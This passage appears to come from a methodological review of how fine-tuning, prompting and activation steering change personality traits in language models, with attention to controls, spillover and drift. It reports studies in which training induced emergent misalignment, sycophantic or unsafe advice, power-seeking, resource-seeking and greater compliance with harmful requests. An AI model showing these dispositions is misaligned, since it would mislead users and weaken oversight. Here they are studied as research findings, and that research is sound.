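Training made the answers roughly 15–33% less variable, which Rajput and colleagues interpret as greater reliability. But they calculated the variance over answers for all 32 profiles, and a model that ignored the requested profile would also have given very consistent answers. The lower variance may therefore partly mean that the trained models distinguished less between the profiles.

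### Learning from reactions to everyday events

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the study with the strongest controls, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. Their training examples contained no questionnaire items or descriptions of a trait. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and how they explain events. They chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their positive opposites.

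For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 short replies to questions such as "What went through your mind?" about everyday situations. The questions and situations were the same for all six beliefs, and words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

They tested the models with an inventory written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The model's choice is the reply it assigns the highest average probability per token. Since there is no rating scale, a tendency to agree or to choose extreme ratings cannot affect the result. The main analysis covered 60 items that asked for something other than an immediate reaction, such as a general self-description, a way of coping or an explanation of why something happened.

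Before training, models chose the reply for a given belief 17% of the time on average, as expected by chance. After training on that belief, they chose it 31–41% of the time. Of the chosen replies with the right tone (negative for a negative belief, positive for a positive one), 46–52% expressed the trained belief, compared with the 33% expected if only tone mattered. The exception was training on the belief of being unlovable, which increased choices of "worthless" replies more than choices of "unlovable" ones.

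Wording shared with the training text explained part of the effect. In one model, answers shifted by 39 percentage points on the items where the correct reply's similarity to the training text most exceeded that of the other five replies. They still shifted by 15 points on the one-third of items where this difference was smallest.

Wu and colleagues also ran an analysis similar to the proportionality test. They tested whether training changed all five kinds of item in the same pattern, scaled by one number for each kind. The shared pattern explained 42% of the variance in the changes, and letting the pattern differ between kinds explained no more, as expected from a single cause. However, they compared averages over 12 items, which could hide large differences between individual items. The data were also reliable enough for a complete description to explain roughly 66% of the variance, so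 some consistent changes did not follow the shared pattern.

Two further results make it less clear that the models acquired a belief about themselves. First, training changed their judgements about other people, including people absent from the training data, by similar amounts. Second, Wu and colleagues corrected one model's choices for how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something." The shift fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Most of the shift therefore came from certain sentences becoming more probable in any context. This could still reflect a belief, since a person who felt incapable might say so in any situation, but it could also happen if the model had only learned a way of talking.

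### Training a belief or stating it in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also prompted untrained models with the beliefs, written as a single sentence or a short description of a person, sometimes with examples from the training data. The most effective prompt for each model shifted its choices by 7–21 points, while training shifted them by 14–24 points.

Training a belief into the model and describing a person in the prompt gave very different results once the researchers' regression controlled for similarity of meaning between the inventory replies and the training text. With this control, the coefficient for the trained belief rose from 0.36 to 0.51, with a wide confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.78, while the coefficient for the description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02. At first sight, the prompt seemed to work only through wording, and training through something else.

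But the prompts also affected behaviour. Wu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an additional option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without this option, models trained to be "incapable" gave "I don't know" a probability of 10–20%, compared with 3–4% for models trained to be "capable". The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 training replies for the incapable belief, so the incapable versions had not simply copied it. Prompts reproduced this and three other behavioural effects in 14 of 16 comparisons across four models.

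Similarity to the inventory replies probably could not, by itself, make a prompted model decline to answer factual questions. Controlling for similarity may therefore have removed part of a real effect, because a good description of an incapable person will resemble what such a person says. There is good evidence that training has an effect beyond wording, but weaker evidence that prompting has none.

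The behavioural effects were only partly specific to each belief. Before running each task, Wu and colleagues predicted which belief would affect it most. Two predictions held in all five sets of trained models. The incapable belief had the largest effect on "I don't know" answers, and the worthless belief most reduced the probability that the model stated a need of its own. Several other measures, such as confidence and trust, changed after training on any negative belief. The unlovable belief had no clear behavioural effect of its own.

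Ordinary rating scales were even less specific. The trained models' scores on established questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities moved in the expected positive or negative direction, but did not distinguish the three kinds of belief. As in the Dark Triad study, the scores mostly reflected a general change.

### A straight line between subjects

If training raises a single tendency, more training should change behaviour on different subjects in a predictable ratio. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a relationship in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave similar advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. Another model classified the replies. They varied the learning rate and other settings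 to produce models that had learned the behaviour to different degrees.

Let p₁ be the rate of unsafe replies on the training subject and p₂ the rate on another subject. The two rates approximately followed the equation

Φ⁻¹(p₂) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p₁)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For example, if a = −1 and b = 0.5, rates of 50%, 84% and 98% on the training subject would correspond to 16%, 31% and 50% on the other subject.

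A single cause could produce this equation. Suppose a model has an underlying tendency η to give unsafe advice, and gives it on subject i whenever λᵢη plus normally distributed noise exceeds a threshold τᵢ. If the noise has a variance of 1, then

Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) = λᵢη − τᵢ

If we write this equation for both subjects and eliminate η, we get a straight line with slope λ₂/λ₁. This slope is a ratio of loadings, so it should be the same however much the training has raised η.

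When Mukherjee and colleagues trained whole models, a line explained at least 90% of the variance for 14 pairs of subjects. Lines fitted to four models also predicted the fifth fairly well, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

The straight line is weaker evidence for a single cause than it might seem, because two separate habits that both grew steadily with training would also produce one. Prompts that differ only in saying "slightly", "fairly" or "extremely" outgoing have the same problem. A harder test is to change the kind of training and see whether the slope stays the same.

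Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers of a model at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of subjects. A single tendency with fixed loadings cannot explain this difference. Training the last layers may have taught models to give unsafe medical advice directly, without raising a general tendency as much. It may also have changed how strongly that tendency affected advice in each subject.

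For sycophancy, the slope was close to 1 whichever layers were trained, as expected if there is a single cause. But the topics may have been too similar for a good test. In the published examples, a named user states a mistaken belief about law or medicine and the model agrees. A model that learned to agree with such users could easily do the same on a new topic.

### More extreme answers after training

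Training can also change a questionnaire score by making a model choose the ends of the scale more often. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. Earlier research had shown that such training makes models behave badly in situations unrelated to code. They also trained a control version on secure code. Each version then played 100 characters and, as each character, answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about moral values. The table shows how often each version chose the lowest or highest rating.

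| Questionnaire | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Moral values | 19% | 48% | 73% |

Neither set of training data involved personality questionnaires, yet extreme ratings on the Big Five Inventory doubled after training on insecure code. The model could still give other numbers. In a separate test, it correctly looked up all 300 numbers, ranging from 0 to 5, in a table. Costa and Vicente suggest that the training damaged its ability to represent distinct characters with nuanced views.

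Reverse-keyed items do not protect against training that makes ratings more extreme. Suppose training moves every rating 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of a five-point scale. A moderately outgoing character who used to rate "I start conversations" at 4 and "I don't talk a lot" at 2 now rates them at 4.5 and 1.5. With the second item reverse-scored, both scores rise from 4 to 4.5, as they would if the character had become more extraverted.

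The change can even pass the proportionality test. If a character's rating of item i was originally λᵢη from the midpoint, and training multiplies that distance by k, the rating changes by

Δᵢ = (k − 1)λᵢη

This is proportional to the loading, although η has not changed.

Testing characters on both sides of the midpoint would help show whether training raised extraversion or only made answers more extreme. More extreme answers make outgoing characters look more outgoing and shy ones shyer, while training that raises extraversion should move both in the same direction. Costa and Vicente's results fit the first pattern. After training on insecure code, the differences between characters' average ratings on the Big Five Inventory grew by 88%, compared with 1% after training on secure code.

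Lulla and colleagues trained their models only on "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", so the same habit of extreme answering could have exaggerated the changes they found and could account for part of the fall in the light models' scores. It cannot explain why the dark models' scores rose, because the untrained models averaged below the midpoint on all three scales, and more extreme answering would have lowered their scores.

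### What the control training must match

The secure-code version shows why comparing with the untrained model is not enough. On the moral questionnaire, more than half of the increase in extreme ratings also occurred after training on secure code. On the Big Five Inventory, none of the increase did, so a control result from one questionnaire may not apply to another.

A good control model is trained on examples with the same format and length as those used to train the trait. If one model learns from one-word answers and another from long essays, they may use a rating scale differently for reasons unrelated to the trait. For the Dark Triad experiment, a suitable control would learn to agree or disagree strongly with statements about furniture or the weather. The number of examples and the training settings should also match, because more training can have larger side effects.

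The same model should also write both sets of examples. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which one model's behaviour passed to another through sequences of numbers. If one model wrote the extraverted replies and another wrote the neutral replies, the trained models might differ because of which model wrote their training data. Wu and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o answer each question with a single response containing a reply for each of the six beliefs and a neutral reply.

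Training on neutral replies can change a model's answers. In three of Wu and colleagues' models, it raised the choice of "worthy" replies by 14–24 points. The models trained to be worthy chose these replies only 5–17 points more often than these controls, so a comparison with the untrained models would have greatly exaggerated the effect of that belief. For the other beliefs, the neutral training could not explain the shift.

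A second control should teach a different trait with the same emotional tone. Without it, a researcher who trained a model to feel incapable could not tell whether its answers became less confident because of that trait or because the training made them gloomier in general.

### What distant behaviour adds

Training can change a model's questionnaire score by teaching it something about answering questionnaires. This explanation is less plausible if the model also says "I don't know" to factual questions more often, since that task has no rating scale and no statements about the self. The task is also further from the training data than another questionnaire about the same trait. A change in such distant behaviour is most informative when researchers predict it in advance and show that training on other traits affects the behaviour less, as Wu and colleagues did.

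The behavioural tasks were limited because they only measured the probability each model assigned to replies the researchers had written in advance. The models did not write their own replies or carry out actions. Scoring prewritten replies made the task about stating a need quite similar to the inventory. A stronger test would give the models ordinary tasks and record how often they gave up or asked for help.

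Training might change behaviour and questionnaire answers separately, so even a large change in behaviour would not prove that the two have the same cause. To test this, researchers could use a questionnaire as one of the subjects in Mukherjee and colleagues' design. They would train many copies of a model by different amounts, in different layers and on different kinds of text, then plot the change in questionnaire score against the change in behaviour. If a single trait caused both changes, all the copies should lie on the same line. If training the last layers changed the answers but hardly affected behaviour, while training the first layers changed both, then training could not be changing the answers only through the trait.

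## What happens to the other traits

Training a model to be more outgoing may also make it more cheerful, less careful or readier to claim that it has feelings. Such changes in untargeted traits are called spillover. Spillover doesn't always count against an intervention, because one trait may cause another. If extraversion makes a model cheerful, raising extraversion alone should make it more cheerful too, and seeing no change would be suspicious.

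### Four sources of spillover

Suppose researchers try to raise a model's extraversion, and its neuroticism score falls. There are four main explanations:

- Extraversion reduces neuroticism in the model.
- The two traits share a cause, such as a generally positive outlook, and the intervention changed that.
- The intervention was fat-handed and changed each trait separately, perhaps because the outgoing people in the training examples also happened to be calm.
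- The change is drift, meaning that the method lowers neuroticism whatever trait it targets.

To help tell these apart, researchers could reverse the experiment by lowering neuroticism and seeing whether extraversion changes. Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021), in *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology*, explain that changing one variable changes another only if a causal path leads from the first to the second. So if extraversion reduces neuroticism but neuroticism has no effect on extraversion, lowering neuroticism should leave extraversion unchanged.

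By the same rule, if the traits only share a cause, changing only one of them should not affect the other. But a prompt or a set of training examples probably works partly by giving the model a more positive outlook. Suppose it works entirely that way, and that one unit of positive outlook raises extraversion by 0.8 and lowers neuroticism by 0.4. Neuroticism then falls by 0.5 for each unit of extraversion gained. In the reversed experiment, which targets neuroticism, extraversion rises by 2 for each unit of neuroticism lost. The product of these two ratios is always 1 when both interventions act only through the shared cause. If extraversion affects neuroticism but not the other way round, the product is 0.

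Drift creates no such relationship. If fine-tuning always lowers neuroticism by 0.3 and raises extraversion by 0.1, those will be the two results even if the traits are unrelated. A fat-handed intervention could produce almost any combination, since the outgoing characters in one set of examples may also be calm, while the calm characters in another set may not be outgoing.

Researchers can also raise extraversion by another method, or run a neutral control that applies the original method with no target trait. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

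| Why neuroticism fell | Lowering neuroticism instead | Raising extraversion by another method | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion reduces it | Extraversion need not change | Same fall per unit of extraversion | No change |
| The traits share a cause | Extraversion rises if the intervention acts on that cause | Same fall if both methods act on that cause | No change |
| The intervention was fat-handed | Depends on the material | Depends on the material | No change |
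| Drift | Extraversion changes by its own usual amount | Depends on the method | Same fall |

Pushing extraversion in the opposite direction is another useful check, because drift should not change sign. Suppose neuroticism falls by 0.5 when extraversion rises by one unit, and rises by 0.1 when extraversion falls by one unit. If drift is the same in both experiments, it lowers neuroticism by 0.2 each time, and the remaining change is a fall of 0.3 for each unit that extraversion rises.

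### Whether different methods agree

Two methods can raise the same score and still have different side effects. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. In their invented numbers, a person with medium total cholesterol has an 80% chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 10% chance if LDL is low and HDL is high. A trial of one cholesterol drug would therefore give a misleading answer about how medium total cholesterol affects heart disease.

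Extraversion in a model could be a similar mixture. If a prompt mainly makes the model more talkative and fine-tuning mainly makes it more self-confident, both might raise its extraversion score by one point, but fine-tuning alone might also make it overrate its abilities. So when two methods affect other traits differently, one of them may have side effects, or extraversion may not be a single trait.

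*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) describes a study of 76,362 nurses that found this kind of mixture in a psychological measure. Over two decades, the quarter of nurses with the highest scores for social integration developed coronary heart disease at a 21% lower rate than the quarter with the lowest. The score combined attendance at religious services, community groups, close friends and marriage. Of these, only frequent attendance at services was clearly associated with heart disease. The associations may not be causal, but they give little reason to expect that a programme for making friends would prevent heart disease, even if it raised the integration score.

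Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods have little in common. If the same model writes both the persona prompt and the fine-tuning examples, it may describe extraverts with the same irrelevant qualities in both, and the two methods will then agree because they share this flaw.

### When the other traits stay the same

A study that finds no spillover to other traits may have missed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how to check. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice and tested them for tendencies the advice did not mention, such as seeking more resources than a task requires. Each model answered every question twice, which showed how much the results varied when nothing had changed.

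The smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which can be calculated from this variation. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this change was about 3 percentage points for the model that reasoned before answering, but 6.5 to 11 points for the other model and for the same model with its reasoning switched off. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Asking the same 30 questions more often would help less, because the number of different questions limits the precision. A ten-item neuroticism scale has the same limitation.

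The trait's score also needs room to change. When Kaplan had another model grade the answers from 1 to 7, 97% of the control model's answers on resource-seeking got a 7. A small shift in the underlying tendency could easily leave such scores unchanged.

Finally, researchers have to decide how small a change counts as none. The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out effects of that size. For spillover, this margin should depend on how far the targeted trait moved. Suppose a theory implies that neuroticism falls by 0.3 for each unit of extraversion, and an intervention raised extraversion by half a unit, so the predicted fall is 0.15. An interval from −0.10 to +0.08 would count against the theory, but one from −0.40 to +0.30 would tell researchers almost nothing because it includes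 both the predicted fall and no change. Researchers should also choose the margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that if they derive it from the data, they can only report which larger effects they have excluded and cannot declare two conditions equivalent.

Even a precise null result may hold for only one way of running the model. Kaplan trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its resource-seeking score was within 3 points of that of a control trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points worse than the control.

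### How much spillover to expect

Correlations between human traits seem to offer a standard for how much the other traits should change. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) prompted three older models to be high or low on one of the six HEXACO traits, which are similar to the Big Five plus honesty-humility. They divided the change in each of the other five traits by the change in the target trait and compared these ratios with regression slopes from 25,914 people. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar ratio for vectors added to a model's activations.

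When the prompts described people low on a trait, the other traits moved in a broadly human pattern. The cosine between the models' ratios (the change in each other trait divided by the change in the target trait) and the human slopes was about 0.55 for all three models. When the prompts described people high on a trait, the cosine was between 0 and −0.29. If the target trait changed the others at a constant rate, the ratios would be the same in both cases. They would differ if the prompts also changed the other traits by a fixed amount regardless of direction, because dividing that amount by a rise in the target gives the opposite sign from dividing it by a fall.

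Limited room for scores to rise probably contributed to the difference between high and low prompts. When a prompt asked Llama for more conscientiousness, its score rose by only 0.008 standard deviations, so Feng and colleagues excluded that case to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. But comparing the changes without dividing them gave the same difference.

Human slopes are an uncertain standard. Feng and colleagues point out that they describe associations, not causal effects. If extraversion and neuroticism are related in people only through a shared cause, changing a model's extraversion alone should leave its neuroticism unchanged, however steep the human slope. A fat-handed prompt that evokes a familiar type of person could therefore match the human slopes better than a perfect intervention would.

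### Twenty-four traits and four methods

The most thorough study of spillover is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026). They targeted 24 traits one at a time and measured all 24 each time. Biologists use the same design to study genes, altering one at a time and recording what happens to the others. Waldorp and colleagues recommend it to psychologists. However, a prompt cannot target a single trait as precisely as a biologist can target a single gene.

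Hunter and colleagues tried to raise traits including agreeableness, narcissism, cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They used four methods for each trait: an instruction in the system prompt, eight example replies in the context, fine-tuning on 50 example replies, and reinforcement learning that rewarded replies expressing the trait. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (from before it was trained as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B.

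The models wrote replies to at least 100 test questions per trait, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each reply expressed the trait. Because none of the measurements came from a questionnaire, a habit of agreeing with statements could not affect the results, though a change in writing style could.

Hunter and colleagues defined the spillover from trait A to trait B as

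S(A→B) = score of B after targeting A − score of B before

To calculate the scores, they turned each rating s into a proportion, q = (s + 0.5)/101, and took its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which stretches the ends of the scale. They then averaged the log-odds over the questions and divided by the standard deviation of the log-odds for trait B among replies from the original model and all the versions altered by the same method.

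They excluded 24 of the 240 attempts because the target had moved by less than 0.2 of these units. That makes sense for estimating spillover, but the failed attempts could have been useful as controls, because a target that hardly moved cannot have caused large changes in other traits.

In the remaining runs, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target (a median ratio of 0.27). The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model type. It ignores the direction of the changes, so random variation counts as spillover and the ratio would be above zero even if no other trait had changed. Runs that moved their target further also moved the other traits further, but any of the four explanations could account for this, since more training can cause more drift.

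Hunter and colleagues then tested what predicts the spillover from fine-tuning, using rank correlations over all pairs of different traits.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the same trait in the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on all the other traits (drift) | 0.58 |
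| Reinforcement learning on the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| Effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning thus had more similar effects across models than different methods had within one model. If links between the traits produced most of the spillover, the method should matter less than it did. But all three models were fine-tuned on the same 50 examples for each trait, so anything else those examples had in common would affect all three. Each model also received the same system prompts, and the spillover from these prompts correlated at 0.83 between models.

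Hunter and colleagues had tried to remove signs of other traits from the examples. They rated every example reply on all the other traits, removed questions whose replies also differed on more than one unintended trait, and had a model rewrite them. They acknowledge that this did not fully work, because natural language always carries cues about many kinds of behaviour. They also say they cannot separate the effects of these cues from the effects of the model or the training.

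In a related experiment, an older Llama model was trained on replies from three other models that had not been asked to show any trait. After training on Qwen3-8B's replies, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the differences between Qwen and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. The choice of model to write the training replies can therefore change many traits that nobody meant to teach.

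Random variation may also have weakened the agreement between methods. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so we don't know how strongly the spillover from fine-tuning would correlate with the spillover from a repeat of the same fine-tuning. If that correlation were only 0.75, the 0.71 correlation between models would be nearly as high as random variation allows.

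### Change without a target

The drift prediction ignores which trait the researchers targeted. To predict how targeting narcissism will affect sycophancy, for example, it takes the average change in sycophancy when the same model was fine-tuned on other traits. This prediction did as well as the one from the system prompt, which targeted the right trait (0.58 for both). Much of the spillover therefore seems to depend on which traits are easy to move and in which direction. This may also explain some of the agreement between models and methods. Subtracting the average change in each trait before calculating the correlations would show how much of the agreement depends on the target.

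Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits lowered its care for users by 0.99 on average, raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. The attempt to make this model care more about users was one of the failures, possibly because of the strong drift in the opposite direction.

As a neutral control, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on examples with the usual format but no target trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the same three traits moved in the same directions, by 0.34, 0.15 and 0.15. Overall, neutral training changed this model's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The average over other targets probably overestimates drift, because many of the targets were unpleasant traits such as spitefulness and narcissism. A model that has become more spiteful may care less about users for that reason.

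Qwen3.5-9B mostly drifted towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and assistant versions. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the training that turned the model into an assistant. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues propose a geometric framework for understanding why training on a few examples can have such wide effects.

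Other studies show that a neutral control can change some traits and not others. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and lowered the rate for Qwen with its reasoning off by 31 points. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained the same Llama model on maths problems and found only modest changes in Dark Triad traits, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. At larger amounts of training, the model drifted less if the method penalised departures from the original model's output.

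### Effects that run in one direction

Fine-tuning on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, averaged over the three models, but fine-tuning on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Similarly, fine-tuning a model to be spiteful raised its power-seeking by 0.43, while fine-tuning it to seek power raised its spitefulness by only 0.12. Across all pairs of traits, the effects in the two directions correlated at only 0.18.

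Honesty and humility may reduce narcissism, but drift can also produce one-sided effects. Even if caring about users and claiming sentience were unrelated in Qwen3.5-9B, the model's average drift would cause fine-tuning on care for users to raise claims of sentience by 0.72, and fine-tuning on claims of sentience to lower care for users by 0.99. Impure training examples could have similar effects. Hunter and colleagues' analysis does not remove either influence before comparing the two directions.

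The effects of reinforcement learning were more symmetrical, with a correlation of 0.56. A shared cause could explain this, but so could the scoring, because the same judge supplied the reward during training and the ratings afterwards. If the judge rated boastful replies high on both narcissism and power-seeking, rewarding either trait would raise both scores. Hunter and colleagues had a second judge rate 1,200 replies, and its ratings correlated with the original ones at 0.92. But it followed the same instructions, so any overlap between the definitions of the traits would have affected its ratings too. The researchers compared the ratings with human judgement only in spot checks.

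Correlations between human traits are symmetrical by definition, so they could not have predicted one-sided effects. Claude Opus 5.5 used published research on people to estimate how each trait should affect the others, and these estimates correlated with the fine-tuning results at 0.32. Its estimates were slightly better without a theory (about 0.35). Some of the largest errors were for cooperation. People who cooperate tend to be kind, but fine-tuning the models to cooperate lowered their agreeableness and care for users by 0.52 each, and raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. These changes look a lot like the drift in Qwen3.5-9B, which may explain more of them than cooperation does.

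Of the four explanations, drift has the most direct support, because neutral training moved the traits and a prediction that ignored the target did well. Fat-handed training material is probably important too. It would explain why models that learned from the same examples changed in similar ways, and the Llama experiment shows that the source of the examples matters. Shared causes may account for some of the rest, particularly the symmetrical effects of reinforcement learning. Some traits may well affect others directly, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

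### Factors across interventions

Hunter and colleagues also looked for shared causes with factor analysis. They treated the altered versions of each model, between 73 and 89 of them, as a population of respondents and analysed 19 of the traits. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy.
- Agreeableness and care for users, as opposed to punitiveness.
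- Honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The factors were nearly the same in all three models. Psychologists compare factors with a congruence coefficient and usually treat two factors as the same if the coefficient is at least 0.85. Here it was at least 0.92, compared with about 0.58 for the best matches in shuffled data. Hunter and colleagues first subtracted the average change for each method, so a constant drift could not have produced the factors. But if some runs drifted further than others, the affected traits would still have risen and fallen together.

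Factors found in a human population reflect differences that already existed between people, but the factors in this study depend on what the researchers' interventions happened to change. Suppose narcissism and power-seeking are separate habits with no common cause, but the examples of power-seeking are also boastful and the examples of narcissism are also domineering. Every intervention on one will then raise the other, and the analysis will find a factor. The same factor will appear in every model that receives the same prompts and examples, so finding it in several models does not show that it is a cause.

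The proportionality test could help here if applied to traits instead of questionnaire items. Narcissism and power-seeking have loadings of 0.86 and 0.81 on the same factor, so an intervention that acted only through that factor would change both by nearly the same number of standard deviations. If it raised narcissism by one standard deviation and power-seeking by 0.2, it must have acted on at least one of them in another way.

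Hidden causes are hard to recover from interventions even under ideal conditions. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) studied a simple case in which all relationships are linear and each intervention changes only one hidden variable. They proved that researchers may need a separate intervention for every hidden variable, because otherwise different causal models can fit the data equally well. In one example, one hidden variable affects another, but a model in which the two are independent gives the same covariances, both before and after an intervention on one of them. Hunter and colleagues had hundreds of interventions, but no evidence that any changed only one factor.

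Hunter and colleagues also looked for the clusters of traits inside a model. In an earlier version of the study, they fine-tuned an older Qwen base model on 24 traits and measured how its activations on neutral prompts changed. All 24 changes pointed partly in the same direction, which looks like drift. After they removed this common part, traits that should have been opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs. Of that version's six behavioural factors, only empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Average activations on neutral prompts may miss a trait that affects the model only in particular situations, so the other factors could still have had a common cause that this check did not find.

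## Adding a trait direction to the activations

Hunter and colleagues first trained a model and then looked for the traits in its activations. Activation steering reverses this order. The researcher first finds a trait direction, then adds it to the model's activations and sees which answers change. The researcher can also vary the strength of the added direction in small steps.

### Finding a direction

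The usual recipe of subtracting one set of average activations from another, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also follows, is called difference of means. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, for example, the researchers used 500 short first-person statements that expressed a trait and 500 that expressed its opposite. They presented each statement as the model's own reply to "Tell me about yourself" and averaged the activations for each set. If the averages are μ₊ and μ₋, the trait direction is

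v = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2

Adding v once (α = 1) moves the activations by the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the trait average, which gives the dose a meaningful unit.

The other method is regression, which uses scores instead of two opposite groups. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. As each character, it answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and explained every answer. The ratings gave each character a score on each trait, and the explanations became a description of the character. The researchers then gave the model each description with ten ordinary questions, such as "What are the primary colors?", and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer they fitted

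s = w·a + b + ε

where s is a trait score, a is the average of the activations for all characters with that score, and the weights w are the trait direction.

Difference of means and regression can give different directions. Suppose one activation equals the trait plus some noise, η + n, and another contains only the noise, n. Outgoing and reserved characters differ on average only in the first activation, so difference of means gives the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers the trait exactly, so regression gives (1, −1). The regression direction is better for reading the trait, but adding it to the activations also changes the second one, which doesn't depend on extraversion. Averaging over characters with the same score, as Frising and Balcells did, should reduce the problem because much of the noise cancels.

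The texts used to build the direction may matter more than the method. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* also tested directions built from "Yes" and "No" answers to whether a statement described the model. It compared which kind of direction had the strongest effect, counting ties as wins. On a 120-item questionnaire, each of the five "Yes"/"No" versions won 19–29% of the comparisons. When the model had to write what it would do in a situation, each won at most 2.1%, while the direction built from whole statements won 89.5%. The "Yes"/"No" versions showed this drop whether they used difference of means or a form of regression. A direction can therefore be fairly good at changing questionnaire answers but poor at changing what the model writes it would do in a situation.

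### What a range of doses adds

Adding the trait direction at one strength and comparing the result with a control shows only whether the score changes. Testing several strengths also shows whether adding more of the direction has a larger effect, whether subtracting it reverses the effect, and at what strength the model stops working properly. A score that rises at one strength and falls at the next is hard to explain as a simple increase in the trait.

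*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* found that a targeted trait's score usually changed almost linearly with the steering dose. The researchers tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters but excluded the smallest Gemma model from this analysis because steering rarely worked on it. For the other 13, they raised and lowered each of the Big Five traits in ten equal steps, from no steering to the dose with the strongest effect. A straight line explained at least 85% of the variance in 89% of the 130 dose-response curves for targeted traits, but in only 41% of the 520 curves for the other traits.

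These results suggest that the directions are reliable controls, but a smooth curve says little about what they control. Let fᵢ(h) be the average rating of item i when the activations are h. Ratings computed from a model's output probabilities change smoothly with the activations, so for a small dose

fᵢ(h + αv) ≈ fᵢ(h) + αgᵢ

where gᵢ is the rate at which the rating changes as the activations move along v. The effect on each item is then approximately αgᵢ, a straight line. This is true of any direction, including one that represents cheerfulness, a liking for the number 5, or nothing in particular.

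For the same reason, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test without loadings is poorly suited to small doses of one vector, just as it is to prompts that differ only in an adverb. Testing whether the gᵢ are proportional to the loadings is more informative.

Larger doses can provide more information because the curves start to bend. If the vector acts only through one trait, the effect on item i is λᵢΔη(α), and the curves for all the items must bend at the same doses. If the vector instead raises both talkativeness, which levels off at a dose of 3, and self-confidence, which levels off at 6, the items about talking will flatten before the items about confidence. Ceilings on the rating scale can also flatten some items early, so this comparison needs log-odds or items that start near the middle of the scale.

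### The proportionality test at each dose

The table gives invented effects of three doses on the ratings of each of the four extraversion items from the earlier example. Effects are in standard deviations, followed in parentheses by the effect divided by the item's loading. Ratings of the reverse-keyed item are flipped only in the last row.

| Item | Loading | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
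| "I am the life of the party" | 0.8 | +0.32 (0.4) | +0.64 (0.8) | +1.10 (1.38) |
| "I start conversations" | 0.6 | +0.24 (0.4) | +0.48 (0.8) | +0.94 (1.57) |
| "I feel comfortable around people" | 0.4 | +0.16 (0.4) | +0.32 (0.8) | +0.78 (1.95) |
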